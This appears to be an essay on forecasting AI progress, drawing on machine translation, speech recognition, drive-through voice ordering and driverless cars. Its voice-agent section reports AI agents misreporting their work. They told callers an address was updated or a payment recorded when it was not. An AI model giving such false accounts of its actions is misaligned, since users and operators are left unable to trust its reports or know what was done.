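Weather bulletins use a small vocabulary and very little grammar. Kittredge (1981) explains in *The Development of Automated Translation Systems in Canada* that almost every sentence belongs to one of five types. A typical sentence is "Rain today ending late this afternoon." METEO looked up each word, tried to fit the words into a known pattern, and generated French from the pattern. If it lacked a word or found no pattern, it sent the sentence to a translator instead of guessing. Most of these failures came from bad punctuation or formatting in the original.

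*The METEO System* (Thouin, 1982) reports that the weather translators received 18,000 words a day, 11,000 of them in the kinds of bulletin that METEO accepted. METEO translated about 80% of those 11,000 words without help and left 20% to people, so it did about half of the office's total work. The 20% does not include the work of checking METEO's translations. Translators only spot-checked these, but Thouin wanted translators to be able to reread and correct them.

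METEO was useful so early because its designers limited it to a narrow domain, as companies later limited driverless cars to certain streets, and made it stop whenever the input fell outside that domain. But when the weather turned dangerous, forecasters sometimes dropped their telegraphic style and wrote full sentences telling people to be on the lookout. METEO couldn't analyse these, so the sentences with the most at stake went to a human. Such sentences made up less than 1% of a typical text, and covering them would have required a far larger program.

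The same team moved on to aircraft maintenance manuals. In an independent test, their new system, AVIATION, produced translations for a little over half of the text. Revisers needed at least twice as long to correct its French as to correct a human first draft, and the total cost came to over 18 cents a word, compared with 14.5 cents for human translation. The manuals were full of phrases such as "wing fold logic tree diagram", in which a program has to work out which noun modifies which. Building the dictionary was an even bigger job. By Kittredge's estimate, a specialist could need several months to write a thousand entries, and the manuals might use tens of thousands of terms. At three months per thousand, 20,000 terms would take one person five years, and the next subject would need a new dictionary.

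### When a first step leads somewhere

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the history of machine translation was typical of artificial intelligence. Two researchers in the field had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus objected in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon. He later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his definition of the fallacy as the belief that research has been moving along a continuum towards AI ever since the first programs, so that any improvement, "no matter how trivial", counts as progress.

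Dreyfus distinguished two ways in which progress can stall. It may become harder and harder, as it does for an object approaching the speed of light, or the method may be incapable of reaching the goal, in which case researchers have to abandon it and try something else. Early gains look the same in both cases as they do when the method is going to succeed.

The fallacy is a fault in the reasoning, so a forecast that rests on it may still come true. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus mocked the prediction, with some justice, since the programs of 1965 played badly. He thought that good chess needed a human sense of where on the board to look. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, a much faster version of what the early programs did.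 Simon's date was thirty years too early, but the early programs had been a step toward the result he predicted.

To forecast how well a translation system will work, it helps to check how closely the remaining cases resemble the finished ones. Langlais, Leplus and colleagues (2005) measured this for weather bulletins in *From the Real World to Real Words*. They collected over four million sentences from two years of bulletins and found that 87% of the sentences in a separate sample already appeared in the collection, ignoring differences in things like days and telephone numbers. Success on one year's bulletins was therefore strong evidence about the next year's. The sentences in the 1954 Georgetown demonstration resembled one another but little else, as a comparison with a random page from a Russian journal would have quickly shown.

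Early progress may stop before a system can work on its own. By 1982 METEO's grammar had reached "some kind of ceiling", as Thouin put it, and he saw little economic sense in extending it to cover rarer sentences. A forecaster who had extended its early progress in a straight line would have wrongly expected it to handle the last fifth of weather bulletins as well as the rest.

### Learning from translations

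Dreyfus took his title from the alchemists, who failed to make gold from lead. He noted that people eventually succeeded, but only after moving from alchemy to chemistry and then to the atomic nucleus. Translation researchers similarly changed the level at which they worked on their problem.

At the end of the 1980s, a group at IBM stopped writing rules and used statistics from large collections of existing translations instead. Hutchins's *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation* relates that Weaver had recommended statistical methods in 1949, but that they then disappeared for almost thirty years. Bar-Hillel had advised against letting a machine choose whichever translation was most frequent.

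Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, illustrate the difference with "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A program that applies grammatical rules to one sentence at a time may well choose the bird. A statistical program can choose the movement, because "duck" near "football" usually has that meaning in its collection of translated novels. The probabilities are illustrative, but the mechanism partly answers Bar-Hillel. People who know about pens and boxes wrote the texts, and their knowledge affects which words they put together, so a program can learn those patterns without an encyclopedia. Weaver was closer to the truth than Bar-Hillel allowed, because the neighbouring words often do settle the meaning for a machine that has learned from enough other text.

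Neural networks became the dominant method in the mid-2010s. A single network now turns the source text into a translation, and training adjusts the whole network together. Large language models learn translation alongside many other uses of language, mostly from texts that are not translations. Older systems had a dictionary and separate stages for analysing grammar, transferring it to the other language and generating sentences, and a mistake in any of these parts could spoil the result. Engineers no longer build those stages, so nobody can rate how ready they are. Centrone and colleagues conclude that the strong performance of language models calls Dreyfus's criticism into question, at least if one judges by behaviour.

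METEO offers a rare comparison of old and new methods on the same job. Langlais and colleagues rebuilt it from their sentence pairs, combining a memory of past translations with a statistical system and a small neural network. Their version performed comparably to the rule-based original and was faster to develop, but the original had probably produced most of the French used to train the new one.

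Adding rules was enough to end the delay for weather bulletins, but general text required a new method, along with more digital text and computing power than anyone had in 1966. This is a problem for anyone who forecasts by tracking parts. An observer who measured the progress of grammars and dictionaries through the 1980s would have seen slow improvement and expected more of it. Hutchins, an expert in the field, wrote in the 1990s that probably most future systems would still need human editing before publication. A forecaster can tell from a list of missing parts that the present method is far from the goal, but not how soon another method will make those parts unnecessary.

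### One sentence at a time

In March 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its neural system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English, about a year and a half after the company made a similar claim for speech recognition. The team used a public test set from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Bilingual crowd workers saw one sentence at a time and scored its translation from 0 to 100. The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for the system and those for professional translators, and the system met that standard.

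Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then asked professional translators to compare the system's output with a human translation. When the translators judged the accuracy of single sentences, they preferred the machine in 50% of cases and the human in 41%, a gap that could be due to chance. When they judged the accuracy of whole articles, they preferred the human in 52% and the machine in 37%. They found the human translation more fluent either way. The switch makes sense because a system that translates each sentence separately can give the same product three different names in one article, and a judge who sees only one sentence can't notice the inconsistency.

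Antonio Toral and colleagues found another problem with the test. About half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English news, and translated text tends to be simpler. Toral's judges, who saw the sentences in context, preferred the human translations of sentences that Chinese journalists had written, but showed no clear preference for the other half. Professional translators were also better than amateurs at telling human translations from machine translations.

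Microsoft's result was sound by its own definition, but that definition covered translating single sentences, which is only one part of translating an article. Some of the hardest remaining problems, such as keeping names and pronouns consistent, arise only across sentences, so a test of separate sentences leaves them out.

WMT has since moved towards whole documents and harder texts. In its 2024 evaluation, general-purpose language models did best in most language pairs, but the organisers titled their findings "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet". The 2025 evaluation covered thirty language pairs, with human judges for half of them. Professionals marked the errors in translations of complete documents, and the organisers chose difficult passages because easy ones had become a poor test of the best systems.

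Outside such tests, whether a person has to check the output depends largely on how much harm an error would do. People read unreviewed translations of web pages and messages every day. Courts have been stricter. In 2018 a federal judge in Kansas excluded drug evidence because a state trooper had used Google Translate to ask a driver for permission to search his car. The program had translated "search" as *buscar*, which means "look for", so the driver might have thought he was being asked about finding the car. A 2024 US health department rule allows hospitals to use machine translation but requires a qualified human translator to review it when the text is critical to a patient's rights or when accuracy is essential.

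Publishing is more permissive. In November 2025 Amazon introduced a service that translates self-published books by machine and labels them as machine translations. Authors can look over a translation before publication or have it published automatically. Many of them can't read the new language, so a customer may be the first person to read the translation.

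## Speech recognition and machines that hold conversations

A machine that talks with people has to interpret language, as a translation program does, but it starts from sound and must answer within a second or two. For decades, engineers built such machines as a chain of four parts. A speech recogniser turns sound into written words, a second program works out what the speaker wants, a third decides what to do and what to reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud.

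### One wrong word

Suppose a driver at a drive-through restaurant says "a large cola without ice, please" while a lorry passes. The recogniser writes "a large cola with ice, please". The second program finds a drink, a size and an instruction about ice, all of which the restaurant offers. The third adds the drink to the order and chooses the reply "One large cola. Anything else?", which the synthesiser pronounces perfectly. The driver gets the wrong drink even though three of the four parts worked correctly.

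The later parts can't catch the mistake because they receive only the text, and people often order cola with ice. If the recogniser had written "a large cola with mice", the next program would have found no match on the menu and could have asked the driver to repeat the order. A plausible error therefore does more damage than a silly one. Reading the order back, including the ice, would let the driver correct the mistake.

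Researchers score recognisers by word error rate, which is the number of words the machine replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words the person spoke. The cola order has one error in six words, or about 17%, and the score would be the same if the machine had instead missed only "please".

For this reason, a word error rate isn't enough to work out how many conversations fail. At a rate of 5%, a twenty-word order contains one wrong word on average. No order fails if the wrong word is always "please" or "um", but they all fail if every order has one wrong word and it is the name of the dish. If all the errors come from one driver in twenty, whose accent the machine can't understand, nineteen orders out of twenty go through. These figures also assume that the other three parts make no mistakes of their own.

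### A thousand words in a quiet room

John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, criticised speech recognition in a 1969 letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America, "Whither Speech Recognition?" He argued that people understand speech largely because they know the language and what someone is likely to say, so a machine that could type whatever it heard would need intelligence and a knowledge of English comparable to a native speaker's. He compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into petrol, and Bell Labs stopped working on speech recognition for some years.

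The Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, was more hopeful. In 1971 it began a five-year programme with unusually clear targets. A system had to accept continuous speech from several cooperative speakers, in a quiet room and through a good microphone. It needed a vocabulary of 1,000 words, but could use an artificial grammar and handle a single limited task. It had to respond correctly to more than 90% of sentences, even if it got some words wrong. This measured the whole job better than a word error rate did.

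Dennis Klatt's 1977 review of the programme gives the final results. The last column is the average number of words the grammar allowed at each point in a sentence.

| System | Sentences understood | Possible next words |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | 95% | 33 |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon), simpler grammar | 91% | 33 |
| Hearsay-II, richer grammar | 74% | 46 |
| HWIM (Bolt Beranek and Newman) | 44% | 195 |
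| System Development Corporation's system | 24% | 105 |

Harpy met the targets with a vocabulary of 1,011 words and five speakers, who each read some sentences aloud first so that the program could adjust to their voice. Its users could ask about a collection of research abstracts. The designers had combined every permitted sentence, with the pronunciation of every word, into a single network, and the program searched for the path through it that best matched the sound. Harpy could therefore use the grammar to help identify words, which avoids some of the errors that a chain of separate stages passes on. If someone said a sentence that was not in the network, Harpy could at best find the nearest one that was.

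The programme succeeded by its own definition, but a forecaster would have learned more from the last column than from the 95% figure. Hearsay-II lost 17 percentage points when its grammar allowed 46 next words instead of 33, and ordinary conversation allows far more than 46. DARPA did not fund the follow-up the researchers wanted.

Recognisers later improved through statistics, as translation did. Researchers at IBM, some of whom went on to build the first statistical translation systems, used large collections of text to estimate which words tend to follow which. Pierce was right that a recogniser needs information about what people are likely to say, but much of it could come from counting word sequences in text. Progress was still slower than some people expected. In 1997 Bill Gates predicted that within ten years speech would work well enough to be a standard way to use a computer. Apple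 did not put its assistant Siri on the iPhone until 2011.

### Parity on the telephone

Switchboard is a collection of telephone calls from the early 1990s in which strangers discuss a set topic. In 1995 a good IBM recogniser got 43% of the words wrong on Switchboard. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that Microsoft's system made slightly fewer errors than professional transcribers on both Switchboard and CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives.

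IBM is also often credited with matching human transcribers, but its researchers disputed that anyone had reached parity. To measure human performance, they had three transcribers work on the same calls, had a fourth person check the results, and used the best transcriber's score.

| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| People, as measured by Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
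| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| People, as measured by IBM | 5.1% | 6.8% |

*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (IBM, 2017) concluded that parity with human transcribers was within reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome. Microsoft reduced its word error rate on Switchboard to 5.1% later that year. As in the translation dispute, whether machines had matched people depended partly on how carefully the human transcribers had worked.

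The difference between the two columns is more useful to a forecaster. The error rate of IBM's best human transcriber was a third higher on calls between friends and relatives than on calls between strangers, while the error rate of IBM's machine was almost twice as high. Nearly all of the machine's training calls resembled Switchboard, the test with strangers, and 36 of the 40 speakers in that test also appeared in the training data.

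Researchers then tried other speakers and rooms. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. On average, the recognisers got 19% of the words wrong for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. The organisers of the 2018 CHiME-5 competition recorded four-person dinner parties with microphones placed around the home. The guests talked over one another while they cooked and ate, and the best entry got about 46% of the words wrong. All of these tests covered only speech recognition, the first part of the chain.

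### Bookings by telephone

In May 2018 Google played recordings of a program called Duplex phoning a hair salon and a restaurant. Duplex said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the people who answered did not seem to notice they were talking to a machine. Google had limited Duplex to a few tasks, such as making bookings and asking about opening hours, and said it could pass a difficult call to a human operator.

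A year later, Google told The New York Times that about 25% of calls started with a human caller, and that a person had to step in on about 15% of the calls the machine began. People were therefore involved in about 36% of calls (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15). The newspaper's reporters managed to make four bookings, three of them through human callers. Google had mentioned the human fallback at the launch, but people who heard only the recordings could not have known how often it was used.

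### Orders at the drive-through

Running engines, children shouting from the back seat, and customers who change their minds mid-sentence make it harder to automate conversation at a restaurant's drive-through. The task is easier in other ways, because the menu is short, the customer wants to finish quickly, and a mistake costs a few dollars.

McDonald's bought a speech company in 2019 to work on automating its order-taking. In June 2021 its chief executive said the system was taking orders at ten Chicago restaurants with about 85% accuracy, and staff had to help with about one order in five. He warned that it was a big leap from ten restaurants to 14,000, with all their menus, accents and weather. Later that year McDonald's sold the unit to IBM, which continued the trial. By 2024 the system was in more than 100 restaurants, and customers were posting videos of its mistakes. McDonald's ended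 the trial that year (Sataua, 2026, *Who's taking your fast-food order?*).

McDonald's plans to introduce a new system, Archy, across its American restaurants from 2027. PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) reports the company's unaudited accuracy figure of above 90%. If both of the company's figures measure the same thing, errors have fallen by at least a third in five years. A one-third reduction is less than a fifth of a nine.

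### Who took the orders at Presto

Presto Automation, a Californian company, told investors in 2022 and 2023 that its drive-through product eliminated human order taking. According to *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the SEC, the American financial regulator, the first version of Presto's own technology used a recogniser to turn the driver's speech into text. Workers abroad, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered every order, and the machine then spoke the confirmation. A more advanced version, which Presto began to test in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders.

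Meanwhile, Presto was reporting a "non-intervention" rate of over 95%. It counted an intervention only when the restaurant's own staff stepped in, so an order that someone in Manila typed in counted as a success. In January 2023 an executive complained internally that the company was advertising this figure although the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto disclosed the details late in 2023, after it learned of the investigation, and admitted that even by its own measure the average across restaurants with its technology was 85%. It settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

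The regulator had to obtain internal records to establish this. The driver heard a machine throughout, and the restaurant's staff rarely had to help, so neither could tell how much of the work the machine did. Companies have also used remote helpers for driverless cars, which raises the same question.

Human fallback may also slow a system's progress. Gee Lefevre, who became Presto's chief executive in 2024, said in Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* that the human agents stepped in too often, which kept the AI from handling the unusual orders it needed to learn from. If he was right, the 70% figure overstated how often the AI needed help. Presto began a test without the agents and warned the restaurants that the system would probably get worse before it got better.

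### Counting orders in 2025 and 2026

Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study* (2025) provides evidence that doesn't come from the companies selling the systems. Its mystery shoppers made 120 visits to three chains that were introducing AI ordering. The AI took the whole order on 72% of visits, and the shoppers received the right food on 81% of those. An employee took over partway through on another 21% of visits, usually because of a special request or a question, and the food was right on 95% of those. So the AI took the order alone and the shopper got the right food on about 58% of all visits. The kitchen, rather than the AI, may have made some of the mistakes.

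Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026) repeated the exercise at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that reportedly used AI. The AI took part in 92 of 120 orders and finished 77 of those (84%). The comparable figure for 2025 is about 77%, but in samples this small the difference could be chance. Order accuracy rose from 82.5% to 90.8%, about the same as the 89.3% for all the drive-throughs in the main study. One customer who asked for chilli instead of fries received and paid for both. Nearly three in ten customers had to repeat part of their order.

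These figures differ from another count at the same three chains. According to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026), QSR Magazine found that AI completed 40% of orders without an employee, twice the previous year's rate. The share of orders AI completes alone could therefore be anywhere from two-fifths to four-fifths, depending on who counts and which visits they include.

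The chains are still expanding their use of AI to take orders. In August 2025 Taco Bell had AI at more than 500 drive-throughs and was publicly reconsidering where to use it, after a customer ordered 18,000 cups of water to get past the machine to a person. By October 2026 it had AI at more than 890, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026). The burger chain Checkers & Rally's handles 1.1 million orders a month with AI and has halved the number that need help from its crew since January. But only 6% of American restaurants used AI to take orders, according to a February 2026 trade association report cited by Restaurant Dive.

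A drive-through can use an AI that finishes four orders in five because an employee with a headset is nearby to take over the rest. The restaurant saves some labour on every order the AI completes, but it can't remove the employee until the AI handles nearly all orders, and none of these counts comes close to that.

### Whole conversations

The newest voice systems replace the four separate parts with a speech-to-speech model, a single neural network that takes in sound and produces sound, so it can use tone and hesitation that a transcript would lose. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether voice systems can use software tools to carry out spoken requests that contain natural stumbles and corrections. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, a speech-to-speech model, completed 60% of the requests, and a traditional chain of separate parts completed 45%. The chain used an older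 language model, which may explain part of the gap.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three speech-to-speech models on 278 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. A simulated caller spoke to the agent, which succeeded only if it left the company's database in the right state and gave the caller the required information. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in writing. The best voice model completed 51% with clear American speech and a quiet line, and 38% with noise, interruptions and varied accents. On the shopping tasks, accents did the most harm, although the effect ranged from 1 percentage point for Google's model to 18 for xAI's. A speech synthesiser produced the accents, so real ones might have different effects.

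Errors still passed from early steps to later ones. The models misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and an agent has to confirm who is calling before it can do anything else for them. The models also failed for other reasons. Ray and colleagues examined 91 failures on tasks that models had been able to do in writing or with easier audio, and blamed the agent for 77 of them. In 26 of those the first serious error was a mishearing, and in 29 it was faulty reasoning. In another 12 the agent made something up, such as saying it had updated an address when it had not.

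Scores on this test then rose quickly. Sierra, the customer-service company that helped create it, reports that the best voice result went from 30% for a model released in August 2025 to 67% for one released in April 2026. By October, a system that pairs OpenAI's GPT Live 1 with its GPT-6 Astra model had reached 82%, according to Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Jarvis*, close to the 85% that GPT-5 had scored in writing. Anyone who judged voice agents by their failures in the summer of 2025 would have badly underestimated how well they would perform a year later.

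The leading systems are again made of parts. A fast model keeps the conversation going while a slower one reasons and uses tools. If the caller changes a request by saying "make it sixty dollars" while several jobs are under way, the system has to identify which job this refers to. Wang and colleagues wrote software to coordinate the two models and compared it with an existing program that does the same. With the same two models, successes on the customer-service test rose from 29 to 192 out of 278. With two other fast models the gains were much smaller, from 29 to 38 and from 2 to 33. The result is still good evidence that joining working parts creates faults that none of them had alone.

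The choice of test also makes a large difference. xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 has a task success rate of 95% on Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* but scores 63% on Sierra's test. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen systems on deliberately difficult calls to an electricity company, each with two to four requests. The systems completed between 17% and 45% of the calls. Overall success was 56% for calls with two requests, 35% for three and 24% for four. The rates for three and four requests are slightly lower than the product rule predicts from the two-request calls, although the longer calls also contained different tasks. Street noise made no difference, but when a television was on in the background, some agents responded to it, and success fell from 39% to 9%.

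In March 2025 the research firm Gartner forecast that by 2029 AI agents would resolve 80% of common customer-service issues without human help. Checking this forecast will require a careful definition of "resolved". In the electricity test, the simulated caller was satisfied at the end of 2,072 calls, but in 54% of those the agent had not done everything correctly. The caller had heard "your payment is recorded" and could not check the account. A company that counts a call as resolved whenever it ends without staff involvement or a complaint would include all of these failures.

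## Driverless cars

A drive-through that gets one order in ten wrong can still be worth running, because a mistake costs a few dollars. A driverless car's mistake can kill someone, so its error rate has to be several orders of magnitude lower before it can drive on its own. It has to see the road and everything on it, predict what other people will do, choose a path, and steer, accelerate and brake. In the 1980s, engineers built machines that could do some of this at motorway speeds.

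### Hands off the wheel

Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the German military university in Munich, fitted a van with cameras and computers that could drive it along an empty stretch of autobahn. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls hearing Dickmanns announce at a 1987 conference that the van had done this at 90 km/h. In 1995 a Mercedes built by his group drove from Munich to Denmark in ordinary traffic. Its computers did about 95% of the driving, and a person took over about every nine kilometres.

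That summer Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan. Its computer steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98%, while the two men worked the accelerator and brake. The 98% therefore measures one component, steering, mostly on highways. Someone had to sit at the wheel the whole way, because nobody knew in advance which 52 miles a person would have to steer.

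The Pentagon's DARPA then offered prizes for vehicles with nobody aboard. In March 2004 fifteen vehicles set off on a 142-mile desert route, and the best got stuck after a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's came first. In 2007 six teams completed a 60-mile course through a mock town on a disused air base, where their vehicles had to obey traffic rules and deal with other cars.

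The 2004 race was a very poor guide to how driverless cars would perform nineteen months later, because the success rate of a long job can rise quickly when the parts improve. But the mock town in the 2007 race had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, so that race was much weaker evidence about city streets than the 2005 race was about deserts. Google hired several of the leading engineers and started its own driverless car project in 2009.

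### Forecasts for 2017 to 2021

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will ride in driverless cars within five years | Waymo, as Google's project is now called, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
| Nissan, 2013 | Several self-driving models ready for sale by 2020 | Nissan sold cars that assist a driver |
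| Ford, 2016 | Taxis without a steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | It did not |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis on a large scale in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began driverless public rides in San Francisco in 2022, and GM shut it down in 2024 |
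| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day, by about 2020 | 4,488 vehicles in all, and about 51,000 rides a day in California, in autumn 2026 |
| Musk, 2019 | A million Teslas that need no one's attention in 2020 | None |

Brin's forecast was off by about three years. Ford's, Nissan's and Musk's were wrong about scope as well as date. Musk was promising a car that could drive itself anywhere, which engineers call level 5. Waymo's cars are meant to be level 4, which means they drive without a human driver but only within a limited operating domain. Brooks (2026) notes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that no company yet claims level 5. Waymo correctly forecast the kind of service it would offer but was badly wrong about its size.

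Some predictions nearly came true, but years late. At the end of 2025 a Tesla owner, David Moss, reported driving from Los Angeles to South Carolina without once taking over from the car. Musk had promised roughly this for 2017, except that Moss had to supervise the car throughout.

Brooks also keeps a chart of twenty predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by 2025, and by his account none has yet come true. That result depends partly on his strict definition of driverless, which excludes taxis that get help from remote staff. The executives were also raising money and competing for engineers, so their public promises were probably further off than what the engineers believed in private.

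Chris Urmson, who once led Google's project, had hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence. By 2019 he said they would join the roads over 30 to 50 years. Brooks took this as support for his own scepticism. A reader then pointed out that Urmson also expected small-scale services within five years, and in another interview had spoken of tens of thousands of vehicles in that time. Small services did arrive, but not with tens of thousands of vehicles.

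### A sceptic's dates

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated forecasts of his own, and he has scored them every New Year since. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year.

| Brooks's forecast | Not before | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | None |
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened near Phoenix in October 2020; Brooks rejects services with remote helpers |
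| Such taxis in ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten during 2026 |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo serves about 15 |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within some area of a major city | 2032 | Brooks conceded in January 2025 that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like this |

A forecast that something will not happen before a given date comes true if nothing happens. Someone who had written "not before 2100" in every row would have scored the same as Brooks on the freeway lane. Only the rows where something did happen are informative. Brooks was right that ten cities would not have such taxis before 2025. He was too pessimistic by a few months about the first city and by years about taxis that stop anywhere, unless one accepts his objection to remote helpers. He had forecast that taxis would not stop anywhere passengers wanted before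 2032, but passengers in San Francisco had this service in 2024, although he complains that Waymo rarely drops him right at his door.

He took a bigger risk in 2019. In response to Musk's prediction of a million cars, he correctly forecast that no Tesla taxis would be operating without a safety driver on 31 December 2020.

Brooks's record suggests that sceptics forecast well while a machine is still failing and less well once it works somewhere. Waymo served three cities at the start of 2025 and five at the end. In January 2026 Brooks thought it had a good chance of reaching ten by the end of the year, and it exceeded that. His forecast about 50 cities still looks safe, because Waymo would have to more than triple its cities during 2027 to prove it wrong.

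### Many kinds of rare event

Cars could handle ordinary traffic long before they could operate without a human driver. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blames unusual situations, or edge cases. In 2016 he remarked that Google's cars had only just learned to recognise leaves, and wondered what a car would do if it met a parade. In August 2023, days after California allowed Cruise and Waymo to operate around the clock throughout San Francisco, a driverless car got stuck in wet concrete.

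Developers of driverless cars usually drive until something goes wrong, fix it, and drive on. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon, argued that this works well if a few common situations cause most of the failures. But it works badly if the failures have a heavy tail, meaning that they come from a huge number of very rare situations.

Suppose three cars each fail once per 1,000 miles. Their engineers drive a million miles and perfectly fix how the cars handle every kind of event that caused a failure.

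| Kinds of event the car mishandles | How often each occurs | Failure rate after the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once in 10,000 miles | Practically none |
| 1,000 | Once in 1 million miles | Once in 2,700 miles |
| 100,000 | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 1,010 miles |

The third team has fixed almost a thousand faults but made its car only 1% better. All three cars had the same failure rate at the start, so a forecaster who knew only that rate could not have told them apart. How often the same fault recurs is a better clue, because if nearly every failure is new, most of the work remains.

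A large fleet can make the long tail of rare events less discouraging, because it meets them sooner. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would meet a once-in-100-million-mile event about every nine months. One fix may also cover many kinds of event. For example, a car that has learned to wait for a parade may also wait for a funeral procession. Marcus doubts that learning systems generalise in this way. Waymo's move into about ten new cities within a year is evidence that they generalise quite well from one city to another, at least after careful mapping and testing.

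Koopman recommended that a car should also be able to detect when it has met something unfamiliar, so that it can respond safely, perhaps by stopping or requesting help. This reduces dangerous failures but leaves more cars stationary.

### How long a nine takes

Andrej Karpathy was working on driverless cars when he developed his "march of nines" rule, which says that every nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. He has estimated that Tesla added two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months.

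METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* implies a much slower pace. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, used a website where Tesla owners log how far their cars go between disengagements, when the driver takes over. It dropped software versions with few recorded miles and gave city and highway driving equal weight. It then converted miles to hours by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways.

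The last step is to convert the average time between disengagements into the length of drive that has an even chance of success. If the hazard rate is constant and the average time between failures is k, the chance of driving for a time t without a failure is e^(−t/k). This is one half when t = k × ln 2, or about 0.69k. If a car averages 200 miles between disengagements, and half of those miles are in the city, it averages five hours between disengagements and has an even chance of completing a drive of about three and a half hours.

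METR found that this length doubled about every 20 months. Each additional nine of reliability takes 3.3 doublings, or about five and a half years at this pace.

Suppose a car now fails once per 100 miles and needs to fail only once per million miles. Its failure rate must fall by a factor of 10,000, which adds four nines of reliability and takes about 13.3 halvings. At 20 months per halving, this takes 22 years. At four months per halving, the pace that METR found for AI agents on software tasks in 2024, it takes 4.4 years. A tenfold error in the starting failure rate would change the first estimate by five and a half years and the second by just over one year.

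The assumed speeds and the ln 2 hardly affect the doubling time, because they multiply every result by the same amount. Owners' habits matter more, and METR acknowledges that people may use the system only where they expect it to work well. If they try a better version on harder roads, the car improves faster than the data indicate. Some drivers also take over because they are nervous or want to change lanes. METR's main reservation is that Waymo is probably far ahead, so the 20-month doubling time, which comes from one company's product, may not describe the technology at its best.

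Waymo's old test reports to California offer a rough check on Karpathy's rule. With a person at the wheel, its cars drove about 1,200 miles per reported disengagement in 2015, 11,000 in 2018 and 30,000 in 2020. The figure fell to 8,000 in 2021 and rose to 17,000 in 2022. The first nine, a roughly tenfold improvement, therefore took about three years, but four years later the cars were still far from a second.

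The public record neither confirms nor refutes Karpathy's rule. Waymo had greatly expanded its testing in San Francisco, where driving is much harder than in the suburbs, and a company can lose nines it has already reached when it widens the operating domain. Waymo also decided which disengagements counted. The reports give dates and miles, while Karpathy's rule is about work, which outsiders can't measure. His recollection and METR's estimate together give a range of roughly 7 to 22 calendar years for four nines.

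### Proving it by driving

Once a car is safe enough, somebody still has to show it. If a car fails λ times per mile on average, its chance of driving M miles without any failure is e^(−λM). Suppose it does drive M miles without one. To be 95% confident that its true rate is below λ, M must be long enough that a car with rate λ would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean run:

e^(−λM) ≤ 0.05, so M ≥ ln 20 / λ, or about 3 / λ

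Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a car has to drive three million miles without a failure to show that it fails less than once in a million miles.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the rule to deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars were actually 20% safer than human drivers, showing it would take about 11 billion miles.

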